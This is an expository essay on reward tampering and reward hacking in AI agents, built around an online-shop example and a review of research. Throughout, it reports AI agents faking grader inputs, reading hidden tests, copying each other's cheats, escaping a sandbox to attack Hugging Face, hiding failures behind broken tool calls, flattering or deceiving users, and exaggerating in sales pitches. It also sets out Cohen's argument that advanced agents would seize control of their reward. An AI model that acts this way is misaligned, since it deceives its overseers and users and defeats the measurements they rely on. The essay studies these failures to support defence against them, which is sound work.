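Tampering has a drawback in this grid that the calculation left out. An agent whose view is full of fake diamonds cannot see where the rocks are. In the diagram, the observation affects the next reward through the agent's next decision (O₂ → A₂ → R₃), so an agent that falsifies O₂ may choose worse actions afterwards. Everitt and colleagues note that this partly offsets the incentive to tamper. If the agent and the reward rule use different observations, there is no such offset and the net incentive is stronger.

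Suppose the shop agent invents 20 orders at $50 each, which adds $1,000 to measured net sales. If it plans its purchases from the dashboard, it will buy 20 pans that nobody wants and have less money for goods that customers do want. If that costs $700 in real sales, the net gain is only $300. If the agent instead plans from its own accurate list of orders, it keeps the full $1,000.

Even a shared record is weak protection here, because an agent that remembers what it made up can subtract it. The taped pictures are different because they hide whatever is behind them. An agent running a shop will nearly always have other information. It reads customers' emails, sees the stock count and deals with couriers, while its reward depends on one figure. Developers who give it better information so that it can do its job also reduce what it loses by falsifying that figure.

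The same agent would have good reason to keep other records accurate. If a record affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that record is to make it more informative. In a fitness example from the 2019 paper on incentives, the incentives to change a tracker's firmware and step count are of this kind, while the incentive to change physical activity is for direct control. In the shop, the stock count helps the agent decide what to buy and does not enter the reward, so even an agent that falsifies the sales figure does best with an accurate stock count.

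### Where the agent acts and where the reward comes from

All of this assumes that the agent acts in the world where the reward is computed. Everitt and colleagues say tampering can occur under that condition and is clearest in *online* training, where the agent learns while it works. The shop would be an online case if each day's sales figure adjusted the agent's behaviour the next day.

In *offline* training, developers gather all the data before training on it. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to this setting in some form but leave the details to later work. How much the results change seems to depend on who produced the data. If human shopkeepers ran the shop and never forged an order, the data contain no forgeries for training to reward. A policy trained on those records could still overestimate what an unusual refund or a strange order would earn, but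 it cannot check those estimates until it starts running the shop.

The separation protects much less if an earlier version of the agent ran the shop, because the false orders it entered while it had access to the order book count as sales in the later training phase. The pause does give the owners time to compare the records with the bank's before anyone trains on them, and it stops the agent from refining a trick from one day to the next. But a false order that survives the check earns the same reward as it would have without the pause.

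The training described earlier, in which the policy makes several attempts before an update, lies between the two. The policy does not change during an attempt, but its actions produce the records that determine the next update.

### The agent that cannot tell the signal from the goal

The diagrams assume an agent that maximises observed reward. An agent with the goal of selling pans would gain nothing from an invented order. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent that has to learn its goal from rewards would come to treat the reward signal itself as the goal, rather than selling pans.

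Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Because the box is never wrong, any tampering that follows can't be attributed to a badly chosen measure.

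The agent looks for an explanation of its past rewards. One explanation, which Cohen calls the *distal model*, is that reward equals the number on the box. Another, the *proximal model*, is that reward equals the number the camera sees. Both fit the agent's history as long as nothing has come between the camera and the box. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so the distal model is false.

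No experiment of this kind can have the opposite result, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. This explains the paper's claim that the agent can never distinguish the message from what it refers to. People may send a reward because something in the world pleased them, but the agent can always conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them. In the shop, a single false order would serve the same purpose as the sheet of paper.

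Cohen set out six assumptions, and they vary a good deal in strength.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another and must work out early in each what earns points. For tasks that vary this much, the assumption is reasonable. Cohen accepts that a system could do some narrow tasks well without any such reasoning. And an agent might understand where reward comes from without pursuing it, an objection that Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* develops for common training methods.

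2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and so will pay for useful information. If one explanation is a billion times likelier than the other and only five rewards remain, a test is pointless. If the two are about equally likely and a test is cheap, a rational agent runs it. Cohen does not think this is inevitable, having deliberately designed an agent for which it fails, but expects ordinary progress to produce agents that plan this way.

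3. The proximal model is not far less plausible than the distal one to begin with. Cohen thinks this fails for a chess program. "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a planet with a computer on it that scores the game. It looks much safer for the shop, where the agent already has to understand orders, refunds and the dashboard. One of the podcast's hosts asked whether trainers could hold up the paper themselves and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal to tell it, such as a button, and the agent could then adopt the theory that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Enough complications of this sort might stop an agent from considering the proximal model at all, and Cohen would like researchers to find out.

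4. The test is cheap compared with what the agent can gain. Cohen considers this very likely, except for *myopic* agents, which care only about the next few rewards. The shop is a mixed case. A false $50 order costs almost nothing and shows up on the dashboard at once, but the reward itself arrives only on day 30. Under the training method described earlier, the number goes to the program that updates the parameters, and the policy need never see it. Cohen's answer to this sort of difficulty is that the word "reward" matters less than its role. Any observation that an agent treats as evidence about its goal, such as the score in a corner of the screen, is something it could interfere with. The dashboard could play that role for the shop agent.

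5. Some available course of action would give the agent lasting control over its reward. Cohen means this on the largest scale, up to taking over the world. People would switch off an agent they caught interfering, so an agent that maximises reward over a long future has to prevent them from doing so. A host suggested that it would be easier for the agent to overwrite the number in its computer's memory. Cohen answered that this would work only until someone intervened. The host also pointed out that powerful groups have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is hard.

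6. A sufficiently advanced agent would defeat the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible. A host asked whether other capable AI systems could hold it in check. Cohen expects those systems to have the same incentive and to accept an offer of maximum reward in exchange for standing aside. That reply works only if the guards also satisfy the first four assumptions. A myopic guard would have little use for a promise about the distant future.

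The last two assumptions support the catastrophic conclusion, but the shop example does not depend on them. The shop agent's reward depends on a single figure on day 30, so a false order has to go unnoticed for only a few weeks. Cohen doubted that the argument would apply to somewhat less advanced agents, because people shut down an agent that does anything that looks bad. This is a good reason to expect few obvious tampering attempts from such agents, but a weaker reason to expect accurate sales records, since a false order looks just like a real one.

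### What no reward signal can teach

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that making an agent treat the reward only as evidence of what people want is not enough by itself to avoid the problem.

Their model gives every state of the world a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

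observed reward in state s = Cₛ(true reward in state s)

In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The corruption function for the shower turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1. The model covers gaming, tampering and accidental faults because it represents only the difference between the true and observed rewards, not its cause.

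"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by *regret*, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. The agent does not know which world that is, so the paper uses worst-case regret, the most regret a policy could have in any world the agent might face. It proves that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

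The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 both for standing in the shower and for baking cakes. In one world, baking is truly worth 1 and the shower 0, so the sensor overstates the shower's reward. In the mirror world, the true rewards are swapped, so the sensor overstates the reward for baking. The observations are identical, so the robot behaves identically in both. Over 10 steps, if it spends x steps in the shower and the rest baking, it loses x reward in the first world and 10 − x in the mirror world. One of those losses is at least 5, which is half of the 10 that the worst possible policy loses.

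The general proof constructs a second world by replacing each true reward r with 1 − r and adjusting the corruption so that the observations stay the same. A policy's total true rewards in the two worlds then add up to the number of steps, so the better it does in one world, the worse it does in the other.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues say their first negative result is not surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. Their second is more troubling because it holds even when corruption is severely limited. Some states are known to be free of corruption, and in the construction used for the proof, at most two of the others are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are plentiful. Even so, there are sets of possible worlds in which an agent that maximises observed reward and one that maximises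 its best estimate of true reward both do almost as badly as possible. With n states that might be corrupt, each agent loses 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, or 0.9 out of a possible 1 when n is 10.

Two false readings are enough to make an agent choose the worst state. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best on the evidence. But the same readings could come from a world in which that state is truly the worst and the state with the lowest reading is truly the best. The agent would see the same evidence there and make the same choice. Caring about true reward does not help, because the agent has no way to learn which readings are false.

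These are worst cases. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues constructed the worlds to make the agents fail, and nobody arranges a real shop's errors that way. But an agent that searches for high readings will tend to find the places where the readings are too high. For this reason, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described the relation between a learning system and its reward function as in some sense adversarial.

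The agents fail because each state is the only source of information about its own reward. The robot learns what the shower is worth only while standing in the shower, so it gets no evidence that the sensor is wrong. The shop has the same problem if its only evidence about March is the March dashboard. A bank statement or a call to a customer would provide outside evidence, which some proposed reward designs rely on.

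A language model would also bring enough outside knowledge of business to predict that owners don't want invented orders. An agent trying to maximise true reward could use that knowledge to discount a suspicious figure. But that knowledge has no effect on the reward when the model is trained on the dashboard. A false $50 order adds $50 to net sales even if the model could explain why the owners would object.

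## How isolated sandboxed graders really are

The diagram of the coding task has no arrow from the agent's actions to the grader because the engineers meant to put the tests out of reach. If agents can tamper with sandboxed graders as easily as with a shop's order book, then real-world rewards add little to a problem developers already have. "Isolated" can mean three things here, and a sandbox can be isolated in one sense without being isolated in the others.

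- *Write isolation*: the agent cannot change the grader's code or the instruments the grader relies on.
- *Read isolation*: the agent cannot see the answers, including the tests that decide the score.
- *Reset isolation*: nothing the agent does lasts beyond the episode.

An agent can tamper with its reward inside a sandbox only if there is a gap in write isolation. If it finds the hidden tests and writes code to fit them, it has cheated, but this is gaming rather than tampering because the tests still work as intended. A gap in reset isolation lets a stolen answer or an altered file from one episode help an agent in another, though the gap itself is neither gaming nor tampering.

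### Tasks an agent can pass without doing them

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, looked for gaps in 1,968 tasks from five command-line agent benchmarks. They instructed three leading models to pass each task's check without solving the problem, and did not show them the grader's code. Another model judged which passing attempts had cheated. The agents cheated successfully on 323 tasks, or 16%. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports the same number of cheating attempts, 3,632, but counts 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. The whole difference is in the Terminal-Bench family of tasks, some of which appear in more than one collection, so it probably comes from different ways of removing duplicates.

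One of the 323 tasks asks the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The grader checks this by running a standard program that lists the available resolutions. Some agents replaced that program with a script that prints the three expected lines. This is input tampering, because the grader's own code was unchanged but its information no longer came from a display.

KernelBench, a benchmark that rewards fast code for graphics chips, had a similar fault. Its grader timed each program with a clock function that the program could replace. A program that made the clock always return zero would appear infinitely fast. In both cases the task ran in a sandbox, but the measurement was still embedded.

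Other agents in the audit read answers from unguarded files, so the 16% includes both gaming and tampering. The figure also measures only what agents can do when asked to cheat, not how often they cheat unasked.

### Cheating that nobody asked for

In an early and much-cited report from June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, had hacked its reward in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Zhong and colleagues cite this figure, which covers reward hacking in general, not only tampering. A participant in a one-week research sprint run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, later ran o3 ten times on one of the tasks, speeding up the training of a model, and it cheated every time. Telling o3 that it had to train a model and could not copy the reference model made no difference, but warning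 it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number to three in ten. Copying a finished model is gaming rather than tampering, because the agent leaves the scoring alone.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) separated the kinds of cheating more carefully. It gave agents multi-step jobs that could be done honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. Following common practice, Thaman left some scoring scripts and background data in the agent's workspace, but the final grader ran outside the sandbox and recomputed the results. Thirteen models, none newer than late 2025, took illegitimate shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model.

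Thaman classed 19% of the shortcuts as tampering, in which an agent changes code or settings that affect the evaluation. The largest class, at 31%, was *sequence manipulation*, in which an agent skips steps and may forge evidence that it did them. In one case, the agent had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It submitted plausible but made-up figures with an empty model file, and the automatic checks in the workspace passed. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition this is input tampering, because the figures did not depend on how good the model was. The true share of tampering is therefore probably above 19%. But the agents could not reach the final grader, so these results show how readily agents interfere with measurements they can reach, not how much reward they gain by doing so.

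Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and the same shortcuts available. No model cheated less on these, and o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Two models that never cheated on the standard tasks cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder runs, although increases that small could be due to chance. A developer who tests a sandbox with easy tasks may conclude that it is secure when the agents had little reason to look for a way around it.

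### Answers within reach

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tests what happens when read isolation fails by adding a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. File monitors recorded every time an agent opened the solution or the tests. Five agents attempted every task under five different instructions, completing 2,183 runs.

| Instruction to the agent | Runs that opened the planted files | Range across the five agents |
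|---|---|---|
| No warning | 36% | 23% to 48% |
| There may be a vulnerability; avoid it | 26% | 12% to 60% |
| There may be an information leak; don't exploit it | 14% | 2% to 52% |
| Don't open files with solutions or tests | 2% | 0% to 7% |
| Don't read this folder | 4% | 0% to 16% |

The first row overstates the misconduct. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. One agent told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. Roth and colleagues point out that the second row is closer to practice, because developers can ask an agent not to cheat but cannot describe a hole they haven't found. Even when the instructions said not to read the folder, one agent that had already run the scripts in it reasoned that running them was not the same as reading them.

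All of this is gaming, since the agents used the answers but did not alter the check. The rates also depend heavily on the kind of opportunity. Roth and colleagues ran four of the same models on two other tests of reward hacking. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where a faulty test makes honest success impossible, and on at most 2% in EvilGenie, another set of programming tasks.

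Roth and colleagues planted the gap themselves, so their experiment cannot show how often ordinary benchmarks have one. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 records of runs on 15 existing benchmarks. It found evidence of exposed answers or controls, and of agents exploiting them, in 67.0% of the records from one science benchmark and 66.7% of the tasks in another, AutoLab. Isolating the container would not prevent some of these exposures. One AutoLab task asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order, and the best known design is public. The agent wrote out that design with no sign of having searched for a solution, and received full marks. The model could have learned the design from its training data.

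### When something survives the reset

A fresh container is a clean start only if the agent can't reach anything left over from earlier attempts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on what agents do when they can see one another's past work. Each agent received its own copy of a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write special cases to satisfy them. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

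Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

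Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents also began to cheat without an example when told in one sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated. In teams that had an empty record and no such sentence, only 4 of 68 agents cheated.

The cheating was mostly gaming. Vaid's definition includes editing the test file, but agents usually wrote code that returned whatever the faulty test expected. The agents were not trained, so their behaviour changed only because of what they had just read, and the effect was easily lost. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated on the next problem in 39% of cases if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, and in 32% if the predecessor had not. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.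 The shared record spreads the cheating, and developers can choose whether to keep one.

Developers do not always know that agents have a channel out of the sandbox, and resetting an agent's container does not erase what it has written on an external website. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs an episode in which AI agents coordinated through a third-party wiki without anyone intending it. The agents described themselves as the subjects of a benchmark and shared answers to identical questions, although the paper finds no robust association between sharing and documented progress.

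### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger failure of isolation occurred at OpenAI in July 2026, during an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

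The trouble began with agents whose tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for a general way to fool or tamper with the automated scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a slightly different emphasis, naming attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. The difference matters because seeking only answers is gaming, while researching how to deceive a scorer is preparation for tampering. METR's reading seems better supported, because both accounts describe agents that already had the secret string and kept going because they thought the scorer would reject it.

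METR's account of the motive is still provisional. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time.

The agents gained no reward from this. They believed that the scorer would examine their activity records to see how they had obtained the string, but OpenAI's version checked only the string. In the period METR studied, they never found a general way to get past the scorer they had imagined. About 7% of the records METR examined contained falsified entries, and the falsifications it found were small tests. The incident is strong evidence that agents will attempt tampering on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that tampering can raise their scores.

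It was also an evaluation, so the agents were not being trained on its outcome, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards used in its public products. In a later test, OpenAI found that the public ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI found milder versions of the same behaviour in training. In May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and unauthorised communication became more common over one run that contributed to the model behind the incident. Training relies on comparing attempts, and such communication undermines that comparison. If one attempt leaves an answer where another can find it, the second may earn a high reward for reading it, and the training update then makes such reading more likely. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July, which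 erased the old message board, but agents had set up a new one by July 8.

### Patching, rerunning and comparing

A leaky sandbox still has an advantage over a shop, because developers can usually repair it and find out what the score should have been. Zhong and colleagues automated the repair with three AI agents. A *hacker* tries to pass the check without doing the task. A *fixer* changes the grader to block whatever worked. A *solver* then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver still passes. This repeats until the hacker can't find another way to cheat or the process reaches its limit of ten rounds.

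To test the repairs, the researchers gave a stronger model descriptions of exploits that other teams had published and told it to use them. Its success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal-Bench, a collection of varied command-line tasks. Without the descriptions, the same model's success rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 39% to 17%. The repairs probably worked better on KernelBench because all its tasks in the study share one grader, so a single good repair protects every task, while Terminal-Bench tasks have their own checks. Repairs can also be too strict. On KernelBench, the researchers replaced the solver with a single reference solution to save effort, and the fixer blocked a legitimate programming tool that the reference solution did not use.

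Simpler measures can prevent many illegitimate shortcuts. When Thaman moved unneeded files out of reach, protected the evaluation files, varied the intermediate outputs and checked each step, the rate of these shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents' task success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. None of the four measures alone achieved more than half of the reduction in shortcuts.

Developers can also correct a score afterwards. The organisers of Terminal-Bench now require a record of every passing attempt on their public leaderboard and give a score of zero if the agent hacked its reward. Shao and colleagues measure how much a shortcut inflated an agent's score by subtracting the score the agent gets without it. Where they could make the comparison, the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. On a task marked from 0 to 1, a difference of 1.00 means the agent owed its entire score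 to the shortcut. One way to get the score without the shortcut is to fix the flaw that allowed it and run the same task again.

The owners of the online shop could borrow part of this by making a test copy of the order software, letting a hacker agent attack it and fixing the flaws it finds. But the test copy would not contain the customers, the couriers, the payment company or the manager who writes the monthly report, and an agent can influence the record through any of them. The solver's test would also rule out the most effective repairs, because they would remove the agent's access to the order book, which an honest shop agent needs. An honest programmer, by comparison, can work just as well after the grader's clock moves to a separate machine.

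Correcting the score is harder still. Suppose the agent has entered 20 false orders at $50 each, raising March's net sales from $18,500 to $19,500. An auditor finds 12 of them and reduces the figure to $18,900. It is still $400 too high, and the auditor can't tell that from the figure itself. If the same agent had cheated on a coding task, the developers could have moved its submitted code to a clean machine and run the original tests. They could also have restarted the whole task, whereas the shop's owners can't repeat a month of sales.

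### A difference of kind or of degree

Sandboxed graders and real-world metrics differ only in degree in how easily an agent can reach them. Agents can alter the inputs to some sandboxed graders, and a shop can take its sales figure from a bank that the agent cannot touch. A carelessly built sandbox may well be easier to tamper with than a carefully audited business. Premise 1 therefore holds for some sandboxed tasks as well as for the shop, and avoiding real-world rewards does not by itself prevent tampering.

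Exposure through a sandbox gap is a mistake, though, whereas the shop agent's access is part of its job.

The ability to recover the true score comes closest to a difference in kind, but even that depends on what developers measure. If they reward an agent for the strength of a new material, they can keep the sample and test it again in another laboratory. They can also recount stock if nobody has sold it in the meantime. But if the agent has influenced a manager's opinion at the end of March, no later measurement will recover the opinion the manager would otherwise have held then.

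Sandboxed tasks keep their advantage only while the agent stays inside the sandbox. OpenAI could rebuild its own service and restart the evaluation, but by then its agents had copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and resetting the sandbox could not undo that.

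## What agents rewarded on real outcomes have done

OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through an unintended gap. Cursor deliberately trains its coding agent, Composer, on the world outside a sandbox. Other developers have trained models on users' ratings, clicks or simulated sales, and several groups have tested agents' ability to make money, without training them on the result. These cases differ in whether the agent could affect its own measurement and whether training rewarded it for the outcome.

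### A coding agent that learns from its users

A sandbox can simulate a programmer's computer quite well but is much worse at simulating the programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor addresses this problem by training on its customers' reactions.

Cursor releases a version of Composer, records how users respond to it and converts the responses into rewards. It then uses the rewards to adjust the model's parameters, tests the new version for regressions and releases it to users if the results are good. One cycle covers billions of tokens and takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Because the cycle is short, the responses come from the version in training or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues expect that using older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point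 where it helps.

Cursor checked the method with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The training improved Composer 1.5 on all three reported measures: the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Edit survival is a real-world outcome metric because it depends on what programmers do with the code in their own projects.

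Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first was to make invalid tool calls. The model often has to call a tool to read a file or run a command, and some calls fail because it has written them incorrectly. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls before training. Composer learned to send a broken call when it was likely to fail at the task, so it never received a negative reward for the failure.

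Training could teach this through the examples that Cursor kept, even though a discarded example has no direct effect on the parameters. Suppose a satisfied user is worth +1 and a dissatisfied one −1, and Composer succeeds at one in five hard requests. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes honest attempts at hard requests less likely. A broken call earns zero. Since the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, the probability that honest attempts lose goes to other actions, including broken calls. On easy requests, where Composer succeeds nine times in ten, an honest attempt earns +0.8 on average, so training makes honest attempts more likely. Training would therefore produce a model that breaks its calls mainly on hard requests.

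A broken call changes which attempts are scored, without improving the user's code or changing the rule that turns a response into a reward. Suppose Composer receives 50 easy requests and 50 hard ones. If it tries them all, Cursor records 55 successes in 100 attempts. If it breaks its calls on every hard request, Cursor records 45 successes in 50 attempts. The recorded success rate rises from 55% to 90%, but users get ten fewer finished tasks. The agent in the online shop could do the same by mistyping the email addresses of customers it expects to be unhappy, so that they never receive a satisfaction survey.

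Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, this is probably input tampering. Cursor expected some calls to fail by accident, but did not intend the failures to depend on how likely the model was to disappoint the user. One could also call it gaming, because Cursor wrote the rule for discarding examples and solved the problem by changing that rule to count broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer broke the calls deliberately, but they offer no evidence about its reasoning, which the definition doesn't require.

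Composer's second trick was to game its reward. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Engineers noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward function.

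In this second case, the data accurately showed that Composer had asked a question and made no edit, but Cursor had put the wrong value on that outcome. A better reward function would not have solved the problem of the broken calls, because those examples never reached it. Jackson and colleagues also argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, but they don't report how often Composer broke its calls.

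### Models trained on users' approval

Composer's rewards come partly from what users do with its code. A thumbs-up records only what a user thinks, which a chatbot can change by talking. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a chatbot would learn to do this. They started with a small Llama model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. Over several rounds, they trained the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones.

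Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings.

| Setting | What the model learned to do | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails out of the user's sight | Say that the booking succeeded, or discourage the user from booking | Input tampering, for the false report |
| Advising a user who is unsure about a harmful act, such as trying smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user goes ahead, enjoys it and gives better ratings | Gaming, by manipulating the user |
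| Talking to a user who wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit | Gaming |
| Answering political questions | Agree strongly with the user, even on extreme views | Gaming |

The false booking is the clearest case of tampering. Users tend to give a bad rating when told about the error and a good one when told the booking went through, so the rating no longer depends on whether a ticket exists. The false booking is input tampering because the ratings served directly as the training signal, although Williams and colleagues mention "feedback tampering" as a possible name for such behaviour.

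The smoking advice could harm a user more than the false booking, but it is further from tampering. The model actually gives the simulated user a pleasant experience, and the user rates that experience accurately. The fault is in rewarding how a user feels within one conversation.

Williams and colleagues accept that most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, so they repeated that experiment with only a small share of users who would. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A company that interviewed a random sample of its customers would mostly hear from people such a model had treated well.

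Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by adding ordinary safety examples, but these had little effect even at 75% of the training data. They then had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Cursor had solved its problem by counting the discarded examples as failures. Williams and colleagues tried that too, but none of their filters was clearly the best.

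When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A definition of tampering that requires an openly stated intention to cheat would miss cases like these.

These results all came from simulated users, and the researchers call the smoking scenario unrealistic. Most conversations lasted one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly worse. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly, but they too are small by current standards. A study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, used real people as raters and offers some support. It found that training on raters' approval could make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

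### The sycophancy episode

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT at the time, after training it with a flawed reward. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially thought that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably increased the shift toward flattery. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

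This is gaming because the ratings correctly recorded that users liked the answers, but OpenAI wanted the model to be useful over a longer time. Flattery can come close to tampering when it gets around a person's judgement, but OpenAI does not describe the model as hiding failures from its raters, as the booking assistant did. OpenAI also hasn't isolated the cause. The update changed the model's use of memory and fresh data at the same time, and OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed.

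OpenAI's A/B tests before release shared a weakness with the reward. They used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model trained to please users was likely to do well on them. The other automatic tests also looked good, but none that could block a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday, staff had seen the problem and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version.

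### Training for clicks and sales

Adverts can be judged by whether people click or buy, which is harder to influence with flattery. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta has trained and deployed to suggest new versions of advertisers' text. Its reward signal came from the past performance of adverts on Facebook. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, people clicked on its adverts 6.7% more often than on those from a model trained to imitate selected adverts.

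AdLlama writes text and takes no part in counting clicks. It could raise the count with a misleading headline, but it cannot add clicks that nobody made. *RELATE* (2026) presents another advertising model, whose reward includes purchases after a click. The reward also covers relevance, factual correctness and compliance with advertising rules, so the developers must have expected sales alone to be a poor guide.

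El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured how models' honesty changes when customers' choices are the only reward. They had two small open models write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches per product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. One training method reinforced the pitch most customers preferred, and the other also taught the model to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then compared the pitches with the original listings and flagged misrepresentation.

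| Model and training method | Win rate against its untrained version | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After the first kind of training, the pitch referred to high-quality materials. After the second, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which the listing did not mention.

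The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The detailed results show that both figures are for Llama, but from different training methods. The 6.3% is its margin over a 50% win rate in a contest between pitches, not an increase in the number of sales. Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation, 57%, or about one more pitch in every 200, but its win rate hardly changed. Misrepresentation rose in all four rows of the results, but they do not show that it caused customers to choose those pitches.

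El and Zou also asked real people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, though nobody in the study bought anything. Participants chose the trained Llama's version 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), so the gain in appeal was not limited to the simulated customers.

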